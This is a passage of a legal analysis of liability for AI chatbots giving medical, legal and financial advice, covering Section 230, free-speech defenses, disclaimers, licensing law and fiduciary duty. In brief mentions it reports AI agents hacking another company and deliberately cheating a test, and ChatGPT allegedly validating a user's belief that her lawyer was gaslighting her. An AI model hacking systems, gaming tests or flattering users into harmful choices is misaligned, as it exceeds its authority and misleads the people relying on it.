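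Almost every website helps its users create content, if only by providing a text box, so courts ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), about a site that matched roommates. The site required users to choose from menus to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. A federal appeals court in California held that the site had helped to develop those answers, so it wasn't immune from a claim of housing discrimination. It was still immune for what users wrote in an open comments box.

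The test doesn't depend on what kind of business runs the service. A clinic with an online forum is immune from liability for its patients' posts, just as Facebook would be, but not for its own doctors' advice, because that advice is the clinic's own information.

### From a forum post to a dosing schedule

Suppose a doctor writes online that patients can taper off an epilepsy drug in three days, when it should take weeks. The table shows three ways a company might pass on this advice, and a fourth case in which its chatbot makes the same mistake by itself.

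| What the company does | Who chose the words? | Is the company immune? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts the doctor's post on a forum | The doctor | Almost certainly |
| Ranks the post in search results | The doctor | Usually |
| Summarizes the post with AI | Mostly the company's AI | Unsettled |
| Gives a user her own schedule through a chatbot | The company's AI | Untested, but probably not |

The forum has the clearest claim to immunity. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, describes a 2025 California ruling, Espinha v. Elite Universe, in which a website was immune even though it had refused to take down accusations that their author had agreed to remove. A forum that left the three-day schedule up after complaints would probably be immune too, though an injured patient could still try to sue the doctor.

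Search engines usually get the same protection. In October 2025 an Illinois court refused to treat Google as the publisher of articles that appeared in searches for the plaintiff, according to the same roundup. Courts disagree more about content that a service recommends to people who never searched for it. Anderson v. TikTok (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia let claims against TikTok go ahead because it regarded the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. It suggested that TikTok might have been immune if the girl had found the video by searching. Quinn Emanuel contrasts this with M.P. v. Meta and Patterson v. Meta, two 2025 decisions in which other courts applied the immunity to recommendation algorithms.

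A company doesn't lose its immunity just by using AI. In Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), a federal court in California held that X was still immune when it used generative AI to moderate users' posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). The same court has been less willing to grant immunity when AI helps produce the content. In Forrest v. Meta (2024), a businessman sued over ads in which scammers impersonated him to promote sham cryptocurrency investments. The court refused to dismiss the case because Meta's tools allegedly determined what the finished ads looked like.

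Bouck v. Meta (March 2026) is closer to the chatbot case because it concerned text that AI wrote. The plaintiffs had bought nearly worthless shares after clicking on Facebook and Instagram ads, and alleged that Meta's AI had generated some of the ads' text and images. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes the judge's account of a Reuters journalist's test. The journalist asked Meta's tool for an ad about earning 10% a week, and it added a line about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck" with a "proven system". The judge held that such wording was "still the creation of Meta", even though scammers had inspired it. On the same day, he dismissed a companion case, Suddeth v. Meta, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads.

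A chatbot that writes a dosing schedule contributes more than Meta's ad tool did, because the user supplies a question rather than a message to embellish. But Bouck was an early ruling by one trial judge, who assumed that the allegations were true. The judge eventually dismissed the case in June 2026, because the plaintiffs were now arguing that Meta's own false statements had led them to buy shares, and federal law bars group lawsuits of that kind under state law. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), also on Goldman's blog, calls this a "switcheroo", because the argument that defeated immunity also defeated the claim. The federal bar applies to group suits, so it wouldn't block a suit by a single investor who followed a chatbot's bad advice.

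The March ruling also rejected Meta's argument that it hadn't known the ads were fraudulent because it relied heavily on software to review them. The judge said Meta had chosen to use software and couldn't plead ignorance on that basis. Goldman's blog objects that the judge didn't properly address the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. But if other judges agree with the ruling, a company won't be able to avoid claims that depend on knowledge by replacing its human reviewers with software.

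### Summaries and chatbots

AI summaries are harder to classify because they mix other people's information with new wording. In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma says that companies often keep their immunity when AI extracts quotes and snippets, as a search engine does. If an AI summary repeats the doctor's three-day schedule accurately, the company can argue that the doctor provided it. But if the summary changed the doctor's "three weeks" to "three days", the dangerous part came from the company's AI.

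Wolf River Electric v. Google may test this. The plaintiff, a Minnesota solar company, says Google's AI Overview showed potential customers a claim that the state attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. The company alleges that this claim appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in the sources the Overview cited (Baughman, 2026, *Defamation by chatbot*). It put its 2024 damages at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), but that decision didn't concern immunity.

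A court in Munich regarded a Google AI Overview as a self-contained statement and ordered the company to stop spreading the false claims in it, according to Connor, a reporter for the German broadcaster DW. Google said it would appeal. Section 230 doesn't apply in Germany, so the ruling is at most an example for American judges.

No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described immunity for such output as an open question.

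### Should generated text have immunity?

The lawyer Jess Miers made an early argument for immunity in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). GZERO Media's *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI* summarizes her argument as saying that users should be responsible for the output because it depends entirely on what they ask for. This is persuasive when someone works hard to get around a chatbot's safeguards. It is much less persuasive when a patient asks how to stop a drug safely and gets the wrong dose, because the chatbot introduced the error.

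Companies might also argue that a chatbot only rearranges what other people wrote in its training data. Baughman, who represents a plaintiff suing Google over AI output, says this defense should fail when the false statement didn't exist until the chatbot produced it. She cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also build sentences from words they already know, and are still liable for libel.

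Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks it doesn't protect ChatGPT's output. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Cox considers the chatbot's maker responsible for what it produces, because immunity is only for services that didn't help to create the content. Judges don't have to follow a legislator's later opinion of a law, but Cox's view fits the text well. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though the Court didn't decide the point.

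Immunity would also leave many injured people with nobody to sue, because a chatbot's answer has no other author. When a website is immune for a user's post, the victim can still try to sue the user. The best policy argument for immunity is that companies afraid of lawsuits might refuse to answer useful questions about health or law. That is a real drawback, but Congress was worried about services having to check millions of strangers' posts, whereas an AI company can test and change its own model.

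### A defense that companies seldom use

In the best-known chatbot cases, AI companies haven't relied on Section 230. Pete Furlong, a researcher who worked on the Garcia case against Character.AI, told Nolan that the company didn't raise it. Google didn't raise it when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists Google's three arguments, which concerned damages, whether anyone else had seen the statements, and whether Google had acted with the required state of mind. OpenAI won Walters v. OpenAI, the leading defamation case over ChatGPT, under ordinary defamation law.

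Furlong takes this as a sign that companies know the defense is weak. They may also be afraid of losing. Google's search business depends on Section 230, and a ruling against its chatbot could give plaintiffs an argument against its other products. Meta did use the defense in Bouck, but there it could point to scammers who had started the ads.

Even where the immunity applies, it may now save companies less money. Much of its value is that a judge can end a case before the expensive exchange of evidence. In August 2026, a federal appeals court covering California held in California v. Meta that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it immunity. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) warns that the ruling will force services to fight longer, more expensive cases.

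### The free speech defense

The First Amendment limits the government's power over speech, including the power of courts to award damages for speech. In *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, Boies Schiller Flexner expects it to become the more important defense for AI companies. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In October 2026, she argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

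Courts first have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. The judge in Garcia wasn't ready to hold that it was at an early stage of the case. Companies can argue that their users have a right to receive information even if no person wrote it. But a company that wins this argument may still lose a claim over bad advice, because the First Amendment has never stopped patients from suing doctors for negligent advice. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, but described malpractice suits as a traditional form of regulation.

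Publishing to the general public gets much more protection. Lowe v. SEC (1985) concerned investment newsletters, and the Court decided it under an exclusion for publishers. In that case, Justice Byron White suggested how to distinguish publishing from practising a profession. A professional takes a client's affairs "personally in hand" and exercises judgment in light of that client's needs, while a publisher writes for readers they don't know. The mushroom guide in the Winter case was clearly a publication.

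Under White's test, a chatbot is close to a publisher when it explains how doctors usually taper epilepsy drugs, but it acts more like a doctor when it asks for a patient's dose and history and writes her a schedule, although the company that runs it will say it never took her on as a patient. The free speech defense is therefore weakest for individual advice, where a chatbot most directly replaces a professional.

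White wrote only for himself and two other justices, and later courts have sometimes protected individual advice. In Hines v. Pardue (2024), a federal appeals court ruled for a retired Texas veterinarian who had emailed advice about animals he hadn't examined. The court held that Texas violated his right to free speech by requiring a physical examination first. AI companies can cite the case, but it concerned a rule about who may give advice, not compensation for someone injured by bad advice.

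The free speech defense is also in tension with Section 230, because a company claiming immunity says the words came from someone else, while the First Amendment defense is easier if the words are its own. Companies can argue both in the alternative, but Crowell & Moring warns in a follow-up to its earlier piece that a feature that generates new content could get neither protection.

### When a warning is enough

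A disclaimer can protect a company as a warning, by changing what a reasonable person would believe or do, or as a contract term, by limiting the user's right to compensation even if she behaved reasonably. Walters v. OpenAI concerned a warning.

A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. The summary wrongly described Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the case, as accused of embezzling from the group. The commentary *Walters v. OpenAI* recounts that the journalist recognized the mistake, checked the real complaint and didn't publish the claim. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial.

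The warnings helped OpenAI because defamation requires a statement that a reasonable reader would take as fact. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's disclaimers ruled this out. It also found that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce false output, which counted against any claim of carelessness. Another Quinn Emanuel publication, *Defamation in the AI Era*, describes the grounds as narrow, since the reader in this case knew that ChatGPT might make things up.

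The journalist could check ChatGPT's summary against the lawsuit itself, but the epilepsy patient asked the chatbot because she didn't know the right answer. She also acted on its advice and was hurt, so her case doesn't depend on whether a hypothetical reader would have believed it. A warning could still help the company show that it took reasonable care, or that she was partly to blame. The warning would help less if the chatbot had then given her a confident day-by-day schedule.

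The Starbuck case shows that companies can't count on disclaimers to end a suit early. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes after he had repeatedly told Google about earlier false statements. Google cited the Walters decision and its own warnings. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, because she had no evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were or who had seen them. She noted that the Georgia court had decided Walters only after both sides had gathered evidence, and that Walters himself hadn't rebutted OpenAI's expert. She didn't decide whether Google's warnings would protect it later in the case.

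### What users sign away

Contract terms can protect a company more than warnings can. After the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, the company cited terms under which use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. It also relied on a clause limiting its liability. OpenAI's US terms have capped damages at $100 or what the user paid over the previous year, whichever is more.

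A doctor normally can't avoid liability for negligence by having the patient sign a waiver. In Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California (1963), a charitable research hospital required a patient to sign a release from liability for negligence before it would admit him. California's supreme court held that the release was void, reasoning that people need medical care and a sick person has no real power to bargain over the terms. Courts in many other states have reached similar results. A doctor who warns a patient that an operation carries a risk of infection won't be liable if an infection occurs despite careful surgery, but a patient who accepts that risk hasn't consented to careless surgery.

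Lawyers face a similar limit. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer can't agree with a client in advance to limit malpractice liability unless the client has a separate lawyer for that agreement. California forbids such agreements altogether. Both professions can sometimes use arbitration clauses, which move a dispute out of court but don't cancel the claim.

The rule in Tunkl isn't confined to doctors, so an injured user could invoke it against OpenAI. She would argue that millions of people rely on ChatGPT for health questions and that nobody can negotiate its terms. OpenAI would argue that a chatbot is optional, more like a gym, whose waivers California courts often enforce. No court seems to have settled this for medical advice from a chatbot. In California, even an enforceable waiver doesn't protect a company from liability for its own fraud or gross negligence.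 A waiver also usually binds only people who accepted it, and Mark Walters never accepted OpenAI's.

A clinic that replaces its doctors with a chatbot gains little from these terms, because it is still providing medical care and a court would probably void its waiver under Tunkl. The terms benefit technology companies that have never had patients or clients.

### How much the defenses are worth

Section 230 explains little of the difference between a chatbot company's liability and a clinic's. It protects companies that host or rank other people's advice, but it did so before chatbots existed, and it also protects a clinic that runs a forum. Companies seldom claim this immunity for advice their chatbots write, and they would probably lose if they did. The First Amendment adds some uncertainty about liability, mostly for general information.

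Disclaimers matter more, especially when the only loss is money. If a woman loses a $200,000 injury claim because she relied on the wrong deadline for suing, a lawyer who gave her the date can't use a contract clause to limit his liability to $100, but a chatbot company can try to. A court is more likely to enforce that clause than it would be if the chatbot's advice had led to a seizure. The economic loss rule might defeat her negligence claim entirely, but even if it didn't, the clause could reduce what she recovers from $200,000 to $100.

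## Licensing law and automated legal advice

Licensing rules forbid a lawyer to cap his liability to a client at $100, and other rules make him answerable for every document he signs. A chatbot company holds no licence and owes none of these duties, but most states make it illegal to practise law without a licence. If that prohibition covers chatbots, it could ban fully automated legal advice, whereas tort law could only make it more expensive.

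In a hypothetical case, a woman sues her landlord after falling on a broken staircase. The landlord asks the court to dismiss the case, and her written reply relies on six court decisions that a chatbot invented. The judge finds out and dismisses the case permanently. In one version, her lawyer generated the reply with the chatbot and filed it unchecked, while in the other she had no lawyer and filed the chatbot's reply herself.

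### When a lawyer files it

A tenant who loses to her landlord after her lawyer cites a nonexistent case can sue the lawyer for malpractice. Competent lawyers confirm that a case exists before they cite it, so she should have little trouble proving negligence. Proving that the negligence harmed her is harder, because she has to persuade a second court that she would have won with a proper brief (the "case within the case").

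A lawyer can owe this duty after little contact with a person. In Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe (1980), a woman met once with a lawyer about her husband, who had become paralyzed in hospital. The lawyer told her he didn't think she had a case. When she consulted another lawyer a year later, the deadline for suing had passed. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld damages of $649,500 against the first lawyer's firm.

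A client can't waive the duties a lawyer owes to the court. The client might accept an unchecked brief at half the price, but in federal court a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. In 2024, the American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties to AI in its Formal Opinion 512. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) summarizes the opinion as requiring lawyers to understand the tools' risks, protect clients' secrets and carefully review AI output before relying on it.

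Judges can punish a lawyer who files a brief without checking it, even if nobody was harmed. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline, one of his lawyers researched a brief with ChatGPT and another signed it without reading the cases it cited, several of which were fake. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, he found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. A doctor who approves an AI draft without reading it is liable only if a patient gets hurt, so the law penalizes nominal oversight more directly when lawyers do it in court than when doctors do.

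The largest penalty so far for an American lawyer came in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. The plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 fake cases and eight invented quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). When this was discovered, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases supposedly supported, which the judge called a coverup. He permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims and ordered two lawyers to pay $110,204.38, consisting of a $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 of the other side's legal fees (Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026)). The case was still ongoing in October 2026.

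Courts are inconsistent about penalizing local attorneys for briefs with fake citations. In an Oregon case, the lead lawyer was not a member of the court's bar and appeared alongside a local attorney. The judge made the local attorney pay 15% of the fees, about $14,200, because his failure to take a meaningful part had let the brief through (Mealey's, *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026)). A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a similar brief but spared the local one a $3,000 sanction. He had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

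These cases have become common. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. Charlotin invites readers to send him cases, so some of the growth may come from better reporting.

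Most of these lawyers paid little or nothing. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 record a payment of more than $1, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. Fines that small may not deter anyone. In a hypothetical example, if a lawyer saved $300 of time per brief by not checking citations and a court caught him once in a hundred briefs, he would save $30,000 for every $3,000 fine. He would have more reason to worry about losing the client's case and then facing a malpractice suit or a suspension.

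### When she files it herself

Without a lawyer, the tenant has nobody to sue for malpractice, and the judge will hold her responsible for the brief because she signed it. Pierga reports that a Missouri appeals court made a self-represented litigant pay $10,000 over an appeal with invented case law, and that a federal court in Michigan fined another litigant $2,900. In January 2026, a federal appeals court in Chicago declined to sanction a man it suspected of citing invented cases, but reminded people without lawyers that "accuracy and honesty matter".

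Such people account for 885 of the American decisions in the database, more than lawyers do. The chatbot company is not a party to their cases and has signed nothing, so the judge can't easily make it pay. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief may have to pay a fine and the opponent's costs, and then compensate the client. If the same text comes straight from a chatbot, the user pays the fine and bears the loss.

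The database also includes only mistakes that courts can easily detect, such as fake cases, which a judge can look up in a minute. If a chatbot tells someone she has three years to sue when she has two, and she never files, no court will see the mistake.

### Where information becomes advice

Unauthorized practice rules vary by state, but they usually let anyone explain the law in general and let only lawyers apply it to a particular person's situation. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey, who wasn't a lawyer, keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a bestseller full of legal forms, because he was writing for the public and had no relationship with individual readers.

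Software has been harder to classify. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and produced wills and contracts from their answers. The state legislature reversed the result within months by exempting software with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. In Janson v. LegalZoom (2011), a Missouri judge allowed a similar claim to proceed against a website that assembled documents from customers' answers. The judge reasoned that people who buy blank forms fill them in themselves, whereas LegalZoom's customers left that work to the company. The parties settled before trial.

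A chatbot goes much further than either product. If the tenant asks how long people in Illinois have to sue over a fall, the answer is general information. If she uploads her medical bills and the landlord's letter and asks whether to accept $8,000, the answer depends on her facts, and no form or questionnaire limits what the chatbot can tell her. Eran Kahana, in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, draws the line at a legal conclusion tailored to a specific user's situation. He wants companies to build systems that refuse to give such conclusions, because a disclaimer doesn't stop a chatbot from giving them.

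### Who can enforce the rule

Unauthorized practice of law is a crime in many states, so prosecutors can bring charges. State supreme courts, bar associations and attorneys general can also act, depending on the state. In 2023 DoNotPay, a company that called its product "the world's first robot lawyer", planned to have AI feed arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court. Its chief executive dropped the plan, saying that state bar officials had warned him he could go to jail.

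Competitors have had less success. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay for practising law without a licence, but a federal judge dismissed the case in November 2023 because the firm hadn't shown that DoNotPay had harmed it.

A breach of the licensing rule doesn't always entitle a user harmed by bad advice to compensation. Missouri lets customers recover three times what they paid for the unauthorized service, so someone who spent $240 on a year's chatbot subscription would get $720, and someone who used the free version would get nothing. The main Illinois statute on unauthorized practice is more generous and lists "actual damages" among its remedies.

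Otherwise she usually has to prove negligence, and the missing licence may not help her do it. The classic case is Brown v. Shyne (1926), in which a chiropractor without a medical licence treated a woman who then became paralyzed. New York's highest court held that practising without a licence didn't show that he had treated her carelessly. The state later changed this by statute, so unlicensed medical practice now counts as evidence of negligence when it injures someone. That would help a New York patient injured by a chatbot's advice if a court agreed that the company had practised medicine. The statute doesn't cover legal advice, so it wouldn't help someone who lost a lawsuit after relying on a chatbot.

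In California, a chatbot user could cite a better precedent, Biakanja v. Irving (1958), to get around the economic loss rule. A notary who wasn't a lawyer drafted a will that left everything to the dead man's sister, but he failed to have it properly witnessed. The will was void, and she inherited only an eighth of the estate. The state's supreme court made the notary compensate her even though she had lost only money and had never hired him, and it counted his unauthorized practice of law against him. OpenAI would answer that the notary had taken on one particular will and knew who would lose if he got it wrong.

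### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The first big test of these rules against a general chatbot is a lawsuit by the insurer Nippon Life. Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer, Nippon Express. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) says it approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019 and stopped paying in November 2021 because it no longer considered her disabled. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. The insurer paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court permanently dismissed the case.

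A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he told her it couldn't be done. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly told her he was. She fired her lawyers, and on 22 January 2025 she filed a motion to reopen the case that, according to Nippon, ChatGPT had drafted. In it she argued, among other things, that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The judge denied the motion three weeks later, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

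Nippon says that she followed the motion with 21 others, a subpoena and eight notices. She also added the insurer to a second lawsuit, in which she has filed 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for the judge to accept disputed facts as established. One filing cited Carr v. Gateway as a 2013 decision from a federal court in South Carolina, but Nippon found no such decision. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 2011, also about arbitration, so ChatGPT may have attached a real name to an invented ruling.

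In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on three grounds:

- OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement agreement.
- It helped her abuse the legal process to harass the insurer.
- It practised law without a licence.

Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation, roughly what it says her filings cost it, and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants an order to stop OpenAI practising law in Illinois. The order could cost OpenAI more than the damages if it meant ChatGPT had to refuse legal questions from everyone in the state.

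OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a person and has no legal expertise to apply, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use a tool to do it, and that the judges in her cases could deal with any bad arguments she made. It also argued that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's first two claims require.

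Nippon replied that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tools. Kalish (2026) reports in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that Nippon argues OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model and knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon has also filed OpenAI's report on an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as taking deliberate steps to cheat a test. Nippon says this description is hard to reconcile with the claim that ChatGPT merely predicts words.

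The first two claims still look weak. Kahana thinks they might survive because they require only that OpenAI could foresee meritless filings. But Nippon's own complaint lists intentional inducement as an element of the contract claim, and software that scans millions of chats for abuse doesn't give anyone at OpenAI knowledge of one woman's settlement. Kahana would prefer a product liability claim for a chatbot built without proper limits. That claim wouldn't require intent, but the economic loss rule would be an obstacle because Nippon lost only money.

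The licensing claim is weaker because Nippon sued OpenAI under the older of two Illinois statutes on unauthorized practice. The Attorney Act, from the 1800s, bars unlicensed persons from practising law, while a 1917 act bars corporations from selling legal services. Kalish calls the 1917 act the obvious fit. Under that act, OpenAI could hardly have argued that ChatGPT is not a person. Even under the Attorney Act, that argument isn't a complete answer, because the defendant is a company. Kalish notes that a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

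Even if Nippon wins, people who get bad legal advice from a chatbot may be no better off. Nippon was Dela Torre's opponent, and it complains that ChatGPT gave her far too much help. A lawyer normally owes the other side no duty of care. But if a lawyer had signed her filings, Nippon could have asked the court to make that lawyer pay its costs, as the defendants did in the winery case. Its suit against OpenAI is partly an attempt to recover such costs even though no licensed lawyer signed the filings.

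If Dela Torre sued OpenAI, she would have to show that the advice harmed her. She had already lost her original claim before she used ChatGPT, so she couldn't blame the chatbot for that loss. OpenAI would also point out that her own lawyer had given her the right answer. A user who missed a deadline because of a chatbot would have a much better case, but a ruling for Nippon on contracts and harassment would do little to help. That user would benefit only if the court held that ChatGPT practised law and that users can claim damages for it.

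### New York's chatbot bill

A bill in the New York Senate, S7263, would prohibit a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting it give any substantive response, information or advice that would amount to the crime of unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill covers professions including medicine, nursing, psychology and law, but it does not cover investment advice.

The bill defines a proprietor as any person, business, institution or government body that owns, operates or deploys a chatbot. The definition excludes developers that license their technology to someone else. If a startup built an advice service for tenants on OpenAI's model, the startup would be liable and OpenAI wouldn't, though OpenAI is the proprietor of ChatGPT. The bill is the reverse of the RISE Act in that it exposes deployers to liability and requires nothing of developers that only license their technology. A lawyer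 who uses AI to draft advice and then gives it to the client would fall outside the ban because no chatbot deals with the client, so deployers would have a reason to keep a professional.

An injured user could sue for her actual damages, and recover her legal costs if the violation was willful. She wouldn't have to prove that the chatbot was a defective product or that the company was careless, and the economic loss rule shouldn't bar her claim because the right to damages would come from the statute. She would still have to show that the advice caused her loss, so a company whose chatbot gives a tenant correct advice may violate the law without owing her damages.

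The bill would require proprietors to tell users that they are talking to AI, but this notice, the most common disclaimer, wouldn't by itself protect proprietors from liability. It is unclear whether the bill would also override a clause capping damages at $100, which is a contract term and not just a notice. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause against a right that the legislature created to protect consumers, but it would be safer for the bill to address it.

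The Senate's internet and technology committee approved the bill in early 2026, but it still needed votes in both chambers and the governor's signature. New York's legislative term ends at the end of 2026, and unfinished bills have to start again in the next term.

### Laws already in force

States have moved faster on mental health. An Illinois law of August 2025 prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but they can't let it talk to clients as a therapist would, and they must review any treatment plan it produces. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It allows chatbots to discuss symptoms such as chest pain, but bars companies from using titles such as "doctor" or phrases that imply that a licensed person is providing the health advice.

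These laws differ most in who can use them:

| Law | Who enforces it | What a misadvised user gets under it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Attorney Act | Courts, on a complaint | Possibly actual damages |
| Missouri's practice-of-law statute | Prosecutors and customers | Three times what she paid |
| Illinois therapy law | State licensing department, with fines up to $10,000 per violation | Nothing |
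| California AB 489 | Health licensing boards | Nothing |
| New York S7263 (a bill) | Users | Actual damages |

Where only an agency can enforce the law, a company's expected cost of breaking it depends on how many investigators the agency has. Users can still cite a breach in an ordinary lawsuit, but they have to establish some other right to compensation. Scott Winters and David Rosenthal, for example, accuse OpenAI in their lawsuit of practising medicine without a licence.

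The federal government has no general licensing law for these professions, so it has policed advertising instead. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused DoNotPay of never testing whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human one. In an order finalized in February 2025, the company agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming that its service works like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The order leaves DoNotPay free under federal law to give legal help without a lawyer, provided it describes the service honestly.

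### People who can't afford a lawyer

The main objection to enforcing licensing rules against chatbots is that many users have no lawyer to turn to instead. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by self-represented people. OpenAI relies on this need when it tells the court that ChatGPT "advances access to justice".

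A tenant facing eviction without a lawyer may miss the deadline to respond and lose automatically. If a chatbot helps her file a mediocre answer on time, she is better off, even if a lawyer would have written a better one. Licensing rules measure the chatbot against a competent lawyer, but her realistic alternative is no help at all. Bar associations also have an interest in limiting competition, which is a reason to be skeptical when lawyers say a ban on automated advice protects the public.

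Dela Torre's story doesn't fit the objection well, because she had a lawyer who gave her correct advice and she replaced him with a chatbot that agreed with her. Cheap legal drafting also costs other people money. Nippon says it spent $300,000 answering filings that took little effort to produce, and a small landlord or an ex-husband in the same position might not be able to defend himself at all.

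The objection is strongest against a ban like New York's, which would apply even to good advice. The ban could also apply to public services. Pierga describes a chatbot that the Alaska court system is developing with a technology company for people without lawyers. If New York's state courts built one that helped people with their own cases, the courts might count as a proprietor under S7263.

A rule that made companies liable only for careless advice would let chatbots answer legal questions, but companies might stop offering those answers for free. Suppose one legal answer in 100,000 is carelessly wrong and costs the user $50,000. The company would owe an average of 50 cents per answer, which is probably more than it earns from an answer to someone on a free plan. It might then refuse legal questions from those users, who are the people least able to pay for a lawyer. A cap on damages for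 free services would make refusal less likely, but the poorest users could then recover less than paying customers for the same harm.

States can also make exceptions to the licensing rules. Since 2020 Utah's supreme court has let approved businesses that aren't law firms provide legal services while it monitors complaints. Kahana proposes a similar system for software. Outside reviewers would vet a product before release, and certification would reduce the developer's liability.

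Courts are unlikely to create exceptions to licensing law. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who weren't lawyers to give New Yorkers sued over debts free advice about a one-page form, and argued that the First Amendment protected them. A trial judge agreed in 2022, but a federal appeals court set the ruling aside in September 2025, holding that the judge had applied too strict a test to New York's rules. Since these volunteers can't count on constitutional protection, a company that charges for its chatbot probably can't either.

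## Fiduciary duty and automated financial advice

A company can register as an investment adviser and let software advise its clients, though it can't get a licence to practise medicine or law by building good software. Companies have offered automated financial advice for more than a decade. The registered company owes its clients the same legal duties whether a person or a program produces the advice. If those duties work as intended, a financial company doesn't reduce its liability by removing its human advisers.

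### The duties of advisers and brokers

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people and companies in the business of advising others about securities, such as shares, bonds and funds, for compensation. In SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau (1963), the Supreme Court treated these advisers as fiduciaries, who must act in their clients' interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, divides this duty into two parts:

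- **Care.** The adviser must understand the client's finances and goals, and reasonably believe that its advice is in that client's best interest. If it manages the account continuously, it must also keep monitoring it.
- **Loyalty.** The adviser must not put its own interests first, and must disclose conflicts of interest fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

A robo-adviser is an automated service that asks clients about their age, income, goals and tolerance for losses, then assigns each a portfolio of funds. It might charge 0.25% a year, or $1,000 on savings of $400,000. SEC staff confirmed in 2017 that robo-advisers owe the same duties as other advisers. The SEC has also said that an adviser's contract with an ordinary client can rarely, if ever, lawfully waive the adviser's liability. A robo-adviser therefore couldn't safely copy OpenAI's clause capping damages at $100.

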